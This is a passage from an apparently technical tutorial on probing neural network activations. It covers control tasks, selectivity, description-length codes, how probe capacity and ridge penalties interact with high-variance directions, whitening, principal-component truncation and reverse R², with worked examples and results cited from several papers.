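| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The perceptron beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags could come from memorisation. The linear probe also memorised a lot. Even when restricted to ten directions, it got 64% of the random tags right. Dropout was the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity at the time, but it did little for the perceptrons. Smaller hidden layers, weight penalties and fewer training sentences worked better, though only at some settings.

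The results were different when the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's control task gave each distinct word a random rule: always choose itself, the first word or the last word. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A perceptron with two hidden layers scored 93.9% and 92.0%. The more powerful probes were clearly more accurate, and they remained more accurate when Hewitt and Liang chose settings for high selectivity (92.8% against 91.0%). They concluded that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear probe.

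Selectivity can also change how one reads a comparison between layers. The linear probe's tagging accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and the probe uses the word's identity to predict the tag.

### What a random-label control can rule out

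Low control accuracy shows that a probe of this form could not have reached its score on the real tags by memorising words. If control accuracy is high, the probe could have memorised them, but it may still have learned a general rule, because training does not force it to use its whole capacity.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty, because real tags depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb) and random tags never do. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which repeats the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. They object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

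Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Its selectivity was therefore the lowest in the comparison, although the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. This assumption fails because activations identify words, and each word determines its random tag.

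The control is much less informative when labels are random for each example instead of each word. Barez and colleagues describe it loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. If no input appears in both the training and test sets, the random training labels don't help predict the test labels, and every probe scores at chance. For a balanced yes-or-no feature, selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points, whatever the probe's capacity. The test can still reveal leaks, such as duplicated texts, but it no longer measures capacity. For features of whole texts, a better control assigns random labels to something that recurs in both sets, such as a topic, a person's name or a prompt template.

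Neither version detects a confound. A probe that detects the format of benchmark questions would fail on random labels and succeed on the real ones, so it would have high selectivity. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, looked for a score that automatically accounts for how much effort it takes to predict the labels with a probe. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, an efficient code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send that label, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't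 have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also give him the information he needs to decode the labels without it.

In the *online code*, Alice and Bob agree on a form of probe and a training procedure, and Alice sends the labels in growing portions. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next portion, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels, the total length is

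$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples and $t_S$ is the size of the whole dataset. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time.

In a set of 1,000 examples of a balanced yes-or-no feature, the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on them gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each later example, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the labels are instead random for each example, the expected total is at least 1,000 bits with any probe. The code is therefore shorter for a feature that the probe can learn from a few examples than for one it has to memorise piece by piece.

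Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the length of the code that describes the weights, which is shorter when the weights do not need to be precise.

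They repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment using perceptrons with two hidden layers. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary probe and the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before the model takes context into account.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
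| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Code length was also more stable. Accuracy misleadingly ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten probe designs at layer 0, while code length never did. Changing the random seed could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code. The variational code gave similar results, and its training procedure removed unneeded hidden units. At layer 0 it left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

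Description length measures how easily a probe can learn the labels, so it reflects effort better than accuracy does. But it doesn't protect against confounds. If every cat text is happy and happiness is easy to decode from the representations, the cat labels will have a very short code even if the probe is using happiness to predict them.

### Should the probe be as powerful as possible?

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate the *mutual information* between a feature $T$ and an activation $R$, that is, how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the feature:

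$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the feature in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate $H(T\mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data, $H_q(T\mid R)$, can never be lower. This gives

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the feature, and the probe with the most accurate probabilities gives the tightest bound. On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the activations encode a feature or the probe has merely learned the task, and Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy.

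The trouble is that a strong probe can compute a feature that the model never computed. Suppose an activation has two entries, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each 0 or 1, and the label is whether exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A perceptron with two hidden units can output

$$\max(0,\,z_1+z_2)-2\max(0,\,z_1+z_2-1),$$

which is right every time. The model stored only the two ingredients, and the probe combined them. (A linear probe is not completely safe from this problem either, since even random nonlinear layers can make such combinations linearly readable.)

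Pimentel and colleagues argued that if no two sentences produce identical activations, then the activations determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about the model. They concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a feature, but left the definition of "easily" to others.

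Their experiments support that conclusion. They trained 50 networks for each estimate, kept the best, and compared multilingual BERT, a language model, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations yielded more information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they yielded 4.2% less. In theory they cannot yield less, because they identify the word and so contain everything that its fastText vector does. The estimate was lower for BERT because the networks learned less well from its activations than from the simpler vectors, so the estimate depended on ease of extraction even though it was designed to ignore it.

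Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, offer one way to define it. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted probes and measure how much the best member of that family improves on a constant guess:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-\min_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2q(T\mid R)\big],$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the loss of the best constant guess. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible probe, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, usable information can grow from layer to layer, as it did in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers. For a balanced yes-or-no feature, a constant guess costs one bit. A logistic regression with an expected loss of 0.3 bits on new data therefore shows that at least 0.7 bits are linearly usable.

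*Pareto Probing* (2020), which Pimentel wrote with other colleagues, compares whole curves of the best accuracy available at each level of probe complexity, rather than choosing one probe family. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the curve for part of speech is almost flat, since going from a rank-10 linear probe to a large perceptron gains 0.3 points. For grammatical parents, going from a bilinear probe to a perceptron with two hidden layers gains 4.9 points. Reporting only one probe per task, whether simple or powerful, would hide this difference.

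Much of the disagreement over probe capacity disappears once the purpose is clear. Someone running a misuse monitor wants the best predictions on new traffic and has no reason to care whether the model or the probe did the last step of the computation. But if the claim is that a model represents a feature linearly, a better score from a multilayer perceptron cannot support it, because that probe isn't restricted to linear functions.

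### What recent work has kept

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses both linear and more powerful probes, for example in the monitors of Tillman and Mossing and of Kramár and colleagues. Researchers also still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) closely follows Hewitt and Liang's method and assigns each distinct word a random part of speech.

Lee and colleagues include the restriction to linear probes in their definition of a linear representation. Under this definition, anyone claiming that a feature is linearly represented must specify the model, layer, feature, dataset, loss function and the largest loss that still counts as success. They also warn that researchers who try only linear probes can't rule out that a nonlinear one would have worked better.

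Others have looked for measures that need no trained probe. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that probe results can change with the regularisation, the optimiser and the data split. They instead measure *manifold capacity* by projecting the activations onto random subspaces and finding how many dimensions are needed to keep the classes separable. Cover's count gives about 128 dimensions for 256 unstructured points with random labels. If a real feature needs far fewer, its classes are well separated.

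As a model worked through 256 nested true-or-false expressions step by step, the capacity for each intermediate result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, then fell again. But probe accuracy stayed high long afterwards. A probe's accuracy can therefore stay near its maximum while the separation between the classes changes a lot.

### One direction against 1,024 dimensions

In an August 2026 study, Nabi tested how much capacity a probe needs to distinguish reasoning problems from factual questions. He used 200 mathematics problems from two benchmarks and 200 trivia questions from two others, matched for length, and recorded 1,024-dimensional activations from the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The table gives each probe's held-out results at its best layer.

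| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Direction of the logistic regression's weights | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Full logistic regression | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Word frequencies, no activations | 96.00% | 0.991 |
| Length only | 64.75% | 0.665 |
| Logistic regression, shuffled labels | 48.75% | 0.482 |

A yes-or-no logistic regression reduces each activation to one number, $w\cdot x+b$, so the full probe also uses only one direction. This undermines Nabi's argument that the full probe should have done better than any single direction if the distinction were spread over several. The second and third rows use the same direction and differ at most in the threshold, so we would expect them to agree. In the first row, a difference of means got 399 of 400 examples right without any optimisation, so it is very unlikely that the probe's high score came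 from excess capacity.

The direction may not correspond to a single feature, because a difference of means also picks up vocabulary, topic and any other confound. A classifier using only word frequencies labeled 384 of the 400 examples correctly, and each benchmark supplied only one of the two labels, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data. The direction was also not unique, since the difference of means and the logistic regression's weights both separated the groups almost perfectly but were about 32 degrees apart on average.

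Nabi acknowledges most of these limits, claiming only that one direction approximately separates "the studied task groups" in one small model, not that he has discovered a reasoning mechanism. He also compared the model with a public version trained further with reinforcement learning. A new probe still reached 99.5%, but the difference of means had changed direction substantially, with an average cosine similarity of 0.45 between the old and new directions. Anyone reusing a probe after further training should therefore test it again and probably refit it.

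### A procedure for choosing and reporting capacity

1. Decide what the score is for. For a monitor, choose the probe that predicts best on realistic new data. For a claim about linear representation, fix the form of the probe before looking at any results.
2. Split the data so that names, templates and near-duplicates do not appear on both sides. Keep a test set that plays no part in choosing $\lambda$, the rank or the layer.
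3. On the same split, fit a difference of means, logistic regressions over a wide range of $\lambda$, and a small perceptron. If held-out scores barely change, choose the simplest probe.
4. If the perceptron is clearly better, report the gap. The model may represent the feature nonlinearly, or the perceptron may have computed it from other features, and the scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.
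5. Retrain the chosen probe with random labels attached to whatever recurs across the split, such as words or topics. If everything that recurs is on one side, shuffle the labels as a check for leaks, and do not present the result as a measure of capacity.
6. Train on successively doubled amounts of data and plot the held-out loss. The same runs provide the online code length at no extra cost, as long as each probe is scored on the next portion of the training data.
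7. Report the number of dimensions and of examples per class, the scaling of the activations, the form of the probe, the values of $\lambda$ tried and how the final one was chosen. Give training, held-out and control scores side by side, with their spread over several seeds and splits.

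## How high-variance features hide weaker ones

A penalty on large weights helps stop a probe from memorising labels, but it also makes a feature harder to read if that feature moves the activations only slightly. Other features often move them much more. A probe can learn to cancel a large unrelated feature, as the vector $(1,-1)$ cancelled happiness in the cat example. But the weaker feature can become hard to read when there are few examples, when the penalty is strong, or when the researcher has first reduced the activations to their most variable directions.

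### Variance and principal components

Suppose a share $p$ of texts have some yes-or-no feature, whose representation vector is $a$. If the feature is independent of all the others, it adds $p(1-p)\lVert a\rVert^2$ to the total variance of the activations. For the same $p$, a vector ten times as long adds a hundred times as much variance.

*Principal components* describe how this variance is distributed. The first component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those before it. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance along component $k$ is its eigenvalue, $s_k$. A component can mix several features, so it may not have a simple meaning.

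Variance in language model representations is often spread very unevenly across components. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first of 768 principal components holds about 93% of the variance in layers 3 to 5, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In untrained copies of the model, it holds only 4 or 5%.

### When a large unrelated feature does no harm

In the cat example, suppose happiness moves the activations by $(100,100)$ instead of $(1,1)$. Happiness now accounts for nearly all the variance, but $(1,-1)$ still cancels it and recovers "cat" exactly. Ordinary least squares, which is linear regression without a penalty, finds this solution as easily as before, because stretching a direction by a factor of 100 only divides the fitted weight by 100 and leaves the predictions unchanged.

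Noisy labels change this only slightly. With $n$ examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the fitted weight along component $k$, which has variance $s_k$, has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n s_k}$. The standard error is ten times larger along a direction with variance 1 than along one with variance 100. But the standard deviation of new activations is ten times smaller along the weaker direction, so each direction adds the same amount, $\sigma^2/n$, to the expected squared error, whatever its variance.

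This calculation needs many more examples than dimensions. With $n$ examples, $d$ dimensions and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the added error is roughly $\sigma^2 d/(n-d)$, which grows as $n$ falls towards $d$. With 1,000 dimensions, the added error is about 11% of the noise variance for 10,000 examples, but ten times the noise variance for 1,100 examples.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and the training algorithm determines which one results. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the shortest one, and ridge regression approaches the same vector as its penalty goes to zero. A researcher with few examples therefore gets some of the effects of a penalty without setting one.

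### How a penalty shrinks weak directions

Suppose the activations and answers have mean zero. Ridge regression then minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\rho\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

This version averages the squared errors, whereas the earlier formula summed them, so the earlier $\lambda$ equals $n\rho$. Let $c_k$ be the probe's weight along component $k$. The components are uncorrelated in the training data, so the loss splits into a separate expression for each,

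$$s_k c_k^2-2g_k c_k+\rho c_k^2,$$

plus a constant, where $g_k$ is the average product of the answer and the activation's position along component $k$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c_k=g_k/(s_k+\rho)$. Without the penalty the weight would be $g_k/s_k$, so the penalty multiplies it by

$$\frac{s_k}{s_k+\rho}.$$

For two components with variances 100 and 1 and a penalty of 10, the factors are $100/110$ and $1/11$. The penalty shrinks the probe's weight to 91% of its unpenalized value along the first component and to 9% along the second.

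A fixed $\lambda$ shrinks the weaker component less as the number of examples grows. With 100 examples, a penalty of $\rho=10$ corresponds to $\lambda=1{,}000$. If the researcher collects 10,000 examples and keeps the same $\lambda$, $\rho$ falls to 0.1 and the weaker component keeps 91% of its weight.

Shrinkage does not always cause classification mistakes. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 10 for happy texts and −10 for others, and the second entry is 1 for cat texts and −1 for others. If all four kinds of text are equally common, a ridge probe for "cat" with $\rho=10$ gives the first entry zero weight and outputs $1/11$ or $-1/11$ instead of 1 or −1. It still classifies every text correctly because the signs are right, but its $R^2$ as a regression is only 0.17.

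Mistakes appear when the large feature also helps to predict the label. Suppose again that 90% of cat texts are happy and 10% of the others are. Least squares would still use only the second entry. With $\rho=10$, the probe's output is instead

$$0.70\,h+0.04\,c,$$

where $h$ and $c$ are 1 or −1 for happiness and "cat". The output always has the sign of $h$, so the probe has become a detector of happiness. It is 90% accurate on similar data and 50% accurate if all four kinds of text are equally common, even though the activations contain a perfect cat signal. Better data would have prevented this, and so would a smaller penalty.

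Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that logistic regression has the same preference. They rewrite the squared length of the weight vector as

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{s_k},\qquad v_k=\sqrt{s_k}\,c_k,$$

where $v_k$ measures how much component $k$ makes the probe's output vary. To get the same variation in output, a probe needs a hundred times as much squared weight along a direction with variance 1 as along one with variance 100. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty finds the shortest weight vector that gives every example a large enough score. It therefore also prefers high-variance directions.

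In one simulation, one input determined the label almost perfectly, and a second input, five times as large, agreed with the label 90% of the time. The remaining inputs were noise. With 1,000 examples and enough noise inputs, logistic regression classified most examples by the large input and memorised the exceptions using the noise. It then did badly on test data in which the large input was unrelated to the label.

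### What standardising and whitening repair

*Standardising* rescales each entry of the activations to a variance of one. *Whitening* does this for each principal component, which also removes the correlations between entries. Both can change the boundary a penalised probe finds. The table shows ridge probes with $\rho=10$ on the confounded cat data.

| Preparation | Probe output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
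| None | 0.70 *h* + 0.04 *c* | 90% |
| Standardising | 0.07 *h* + 0.09 *c* | 100% |
| Whitening | 0.09 *c* | 100% |

After whitening, every $s_k$ is 1, so the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the probe keeps the direction that least squares would find. Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means, $\theta$, by $\Sigma^{-1}$ for a similar purpose.

Standardising worked here because happiness had its own entry. Suppose instead that the activations have variance 100 along the diagonal $(1,1)$ and variance 1 along $(1,-1)$. Each entry then has variance 50.5, so standardising divides both by the same number, and the diagonal still has a hundred times as much variance as the other direction.

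The drawback of whitening is that it enlarges every weak direction, including those that contain only noise. It multiplies a direction with variance 0.0001 by 100, whether that direction carries a feature or rounding error. If there are fewer examples than dimensions and the examples are in general position, whitening them with their own covariance puts every pair at exactly the same distance, however far apart they were originally. Training examples with the same label then lose their clustering, which is one reason that probes generalise.

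Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting each eigenvalue of the estimated covariance, which limits how much whitening amplifies the directions with the least variance. In their simulation, logistic regression on whitened data was almost perfect when there were fewer noise inputs than examples, and still much better than without whitening when there were more. Whitening also made probes more robust on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. However, it amplifies weak features whether or not they are the intended ones, so a confound that is weaker than the intended feature becomes easier for the probe to use.

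Rescaling matters even more for methods that compare activations directly, because they have no trained weights that could cancel out the high-variance features. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) measures associations between sets of words by the cosine similarity of their vectors. In GPT-2, the average cosine between word vectors was 0.997, so nearly all of them pointed the same way. Whitening changed the effect size in a test of health-related words from −0.01 to 1.55. In a version of RoBERTa, whitening made a significant association in the same test disappear. A result that depends this much on scaling needs further evidence to show which version is right.

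### Keeping only the top components

Some researchers keep only the first $m$ principal components and train the probe on those. Ridge regression shrinks the weights gradually, but this procedure leaves the first $m$ weights unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If the feature lies in the discarded components, the probe cannot recover it, however much labelled data is available.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe could identify which dataset a test example belonged to. The two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components, which together held less than 13% of the variance. Anyone who looked only at the plot would have concluded that the activations did not distinguish the two groups.

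Discarding components can still help when labels are scarce, because the probe then has fewer weights to estimate. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out this trade-off in a simple model with two stages:

1. Compute principal components from a set of unlabelled examples and keep the first $m$.
2. Fit a linear regression on a separate, labelled set, using only the positions along those components.

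In their model, one direction has high variance and all the others have variance 1. They derive exact formulas for the error when the numbers of examples and dimensions are both large, and identify three sources of error besides the noise in a new label.

**Missing signal** is the part of the true weight vector that the regression cannot recover, either because it lies in discarded components or because there are too few labelled examples to estimate it.

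**Leaked signal** also comes from discarded components, but the regression wrongly attributes it to the kept ones. Suppose the labelled data have variance 100 along one direction, and the first stage keeps a direction 10 degrees away. Suppose also that the label depends only on the discarded direction at right angles to the kept one. The true weight on the kept direction is zero, but the regression gives it a weight of about 0.17 because positions along the two directions are correlated. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It improves predictions on similar data but makes the probe vector misleading. The leak was small in the cases that Njaradi and colleagues examined.

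The remaining source of error is **variance** from estimating the weights. When there are fewer components ($m$) than labelled examples ($n$), this variance is proportional to $m/(n-m)$, as in least squares but with $m$ in place of $d$. Reducing $m$ lowers the variance but tends to increase the missing signal.

If the label depends on the high-variance direction, the best choice of $m$ depends on how many labelled and unlabelled examples are available. With few of either, the estimated components are unreliable and it is better to keep them all. With many unlabelled examples and few labelled ones, it is best to keep only a few components. With many labelled examples, there is little reason to discard any. A stronger ridge penalty makes discarding components useful in fewer cases, since the penalty already limits the variance of the fitted weights.

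Njaradi and colleagues then trained probes for the sentiment of film reviews on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. They computed the components from the kind of text used to train the model. With 2,000 labelled reviews, probes on the later versions of the model were most accurate with an intermediate number of components. With all 67,349 reviews, accuracy kept rising as they added components. With only 100, the best number was large again but varied a lot between runs. They suggest that the model's dominant directions had little to do with sentiment, so keeping only a few components would have lost the signal.

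They also found that a probe with the best $m$ always matched or beat a probe on all 512 dimensions. This result was guaranteed, because 512 was one of the 14 values of $m$ they tried, and they chose the best value using the same validation accuracy that they reported. A fair comparison would choose $m$ on one set of reviews and measure accuracy on another.

In a more convincing test, the researchers replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, which makes the weights harder to estimate, and computed the components from the task's own data. For sentiment, the best number of components fell from 273 to 106, averaged over model versions and training set sizes. Across nine language tasks, the average fell from 185 to 99, and in a larger Pythia model it fell from 321 to 147. The main exception was the smallest dataset, with 634 training examples, where the best number rose.

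### Why easy features take up more variance

A feature's variance would be a useful guide to its importance if the features that matter most for a model's outputs also had the most variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several equally important features.

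Their simplest network was a four-layer perceptron with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The "easy" output was the value of a single input, and the "hard" output was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were independent, and the trained network computed both perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, using linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value.

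The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Since both features were equally common, the easy feature's representation vector must have been about three times as long as the hard one's. The first two principal components separated the activations by the easy feature but barely by the hard one. Yet a linear probe could recover both features from this layer, because the network's linear output layer predicted both correctly every time.

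The easy feature may explain more variance because the network learned it first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it well, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute the hard feature, whether a sum is odd, through various intermediate steps. These steps take up variance that the final answer alone does not predict. The researchers therefore also predicted the activations from all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. The gap disappeared when they measured variance this way and also taught the hard feature first. When the network learned both features together, the same measure still showed a large gap.

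Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than features present in half of them. Part of this difference follows from the formula $p(1-p)\lVert a\rVert^2$, by which a feature with a frequency of 10% has only 36% of the variance of an equally long feature with a frequency of 50%. This matters for probing because many of the features that monitors are meant to detect, such as requests for help with an attack, are rare.

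The preference for easy features has exceptions:

- With moderate dropout and the popular training algorithm Adam, fully trained perceptrons slightly favoured the hard feature.
- Image classifiers of the ResNet type gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although they learned colour first. When the images contained three objects and each label had only two values, colour and texture took more variance than shape.
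- In transformers (the type of network behind language models) that classified strings of nested brackets, the depth of nesting explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. Just before the output, the simplest feature did.

The experiments show that a network can compute two features equally well and still give one of them ten times the variance of the other. Classifiers trained on the activations also relied more on the easy feature when both features were good predictors of the label. However, a feature's difficulty alone is not enough to predict its variance in a particular layer of a particular model. The experiments also used small networks trained on labelled tasks, whereas a language model learns from text without a list of features to report.

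### Effects on plots and comparisons between models

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, examines how this affects common methods of analysis. Plots of the first few principal components are the most obvious case. In the 2024 experiments, networks had to keep at least four components to compute the hard feature better than chance, while two were enough for the easy one. Training a network on more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components.

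*Representational similarity analysis* compares two networks, or a network and a brain, without matching their dimensions. The researcher measures the distance between each system's activations for every pair of inputs, then checks whether the two lists of distances are correlated. The average squared distance between two activations is twice their total variance, so a feature that explains 50% of the variance also accounts for 50% of the average squared distance. A feature that explains 5% of the variance has little influence on the result.

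Lampinen and colleagues measured how similar networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature were to networks that computed only one of them. The two-feature networks looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained only on hard features looked less similar to other networks with identical training than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs. Two systems can therefore score as highly similar mainly because they share their easiest features.

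Giving every direction equal weight doesn't always solve this problem. In the small network with two outputs, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect the output, so an equally weighted comparison would consist mostly of dimensions that have no effect. Changing the activations is a better test of whether a feature matters, but researchers often use principal components or regressions to choose which directions to change, so they can confirm that a strong feature matters without ever testing a weak one.

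A probe trained on labels has an advantage here because the labels specify which feature to look for, though the researcher must first think of that feature. With enough examples and a suitable penalty, the probe can find a direction that accounts for little of the total variance.

### Predicting the activations from the features

A probe's score does not indicate how much of the activations' variance a feature accounts for. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt propose reporting this separately, by reversing the regression. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), they predict each activation $x$ from the feature values $z$ and calculate

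$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-Wz-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}x\rVert^2},$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting weights and offset. This *reverse* $R^2$ is the same kind of measurement that the 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues used for single features. The ordinary score, for predicting features from activations, is the *forward* $R^2$.

The forward $R^2$, which measures how well the activation predicts the features, can be very different from the reverse $R^2$, which measures how well the features predict the activation. Suppose an activation has ten entries, each with variance 1. The first two are the features, and the other eight are unrelated to them. A linear probe can recover both features perfectly, so the forward $R^2$ is 1. The features account for 20% of the activation's variance, so the reverse $R^2$ is 0.2.

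The researchers compared trained and untrained networks in a simulation. They drew two numbers at random, turned them into 256 inputs using fixed random cosine functions, and passed these through a small network. They trained some networks so that a linear readout of their activations would recover the two numbers. Some of this training used strong *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights throughout the network, and some used none. The other networks kept their random starting weights. The table gives the results for networks with 1,024 units.

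| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, strong weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The untrained network reached a forward $R^2$ near 1 with only about 100 units. Each unit computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough different functions can approximate any sufficiently smooth one. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this for *random feature maps*, which are large collections of randomly chosen functions. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly even when the network has learned nothing. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

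The difference between the two trained networks fits the earlier calculation about squared weights. Reading a feature from a low-variance direction requires large readout weights. If training penalises those weights, the network can reduce the penalty by giving the feature more variance. Kutluozen and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Their result is consistent with it, but they penalised all of the network's weights, not just the readout weights.

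The next experiments used vision models, including DINOv3, which learns from images without labels. The models were shown computer-generated scenes and probed for 12 coordinates that gave the positions of people and animals. With a fixed ridge penalty, the forward $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised these to 0.91 and 0.66. The untrained activations had much less variance, so the fixed penalty had shrunk the probe's weights far more for the untrained model, which accounted for about half of the apparent benefit of training.

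The reverse $R^2$ was 0.19 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. The researchers compare such values with a maximum, since $r$ independent features cannot explain more variance than the first $r$ principal components. In one of the two drawing styles, the maximum for the trained model was 0.61, and the positions explained 0.21 of the variance, about 35% of that maximum.

A higher reverse $R^2$ does not mean a better model. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the untrained copy of DINOv3 had a higher reverse $R^2$ than the trained model (0.61 against 0.09) but a lower forward score (0.16 against 0.42). The untrained network's activations varied along very few directions, mostly with basic properties of the image. Among DINOv3 models of different sizes, the larger ones had higher forward scores and lower reverse scores on the drawn scenes, as expected if they also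 represent more features outside the tested set.

Kutluozen and colleagues count a representation as a "linear world model" only if the chosen features explain most of its variance. This standard is much stricter than the usual claim of linear representation, which a language model could satisfy with thousands of features, each explaining a tiny share of the variance. A low reverse $R^2$ for sentiment would show that sentiment is one small part of the activations, which is compatible with the usual claim. The researcher should therefore take care with penalties and with discarding components.

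### Low variance does not mean unimportant

Lampinen and colleagues also steered their perceptron by adding or subtracting the difference of means for one feature at a time. This reversed the network's output for that feature on every input and did not affect the other output unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one because its two values were closer together. The network relied completely on the hard feature, even though it accounted for just 5% of the variance.

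*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found something similar in GPT-2, where two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after an early layer. Salfati kept only the first $m$ principal components of the activations in the middle layers and measured the model's *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
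|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Removing about 0.1% of the variance in GPT-2's activations roughly tripled its perplexity. The test used only 16 samples of text, and part of the increase may have come from giving later layers activations unlike those in training. Still, even a researcher who kept 99% of the variance would have discarded information that GPT-2 uses to predict words.

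## When features overlap: the limits of a linear readout

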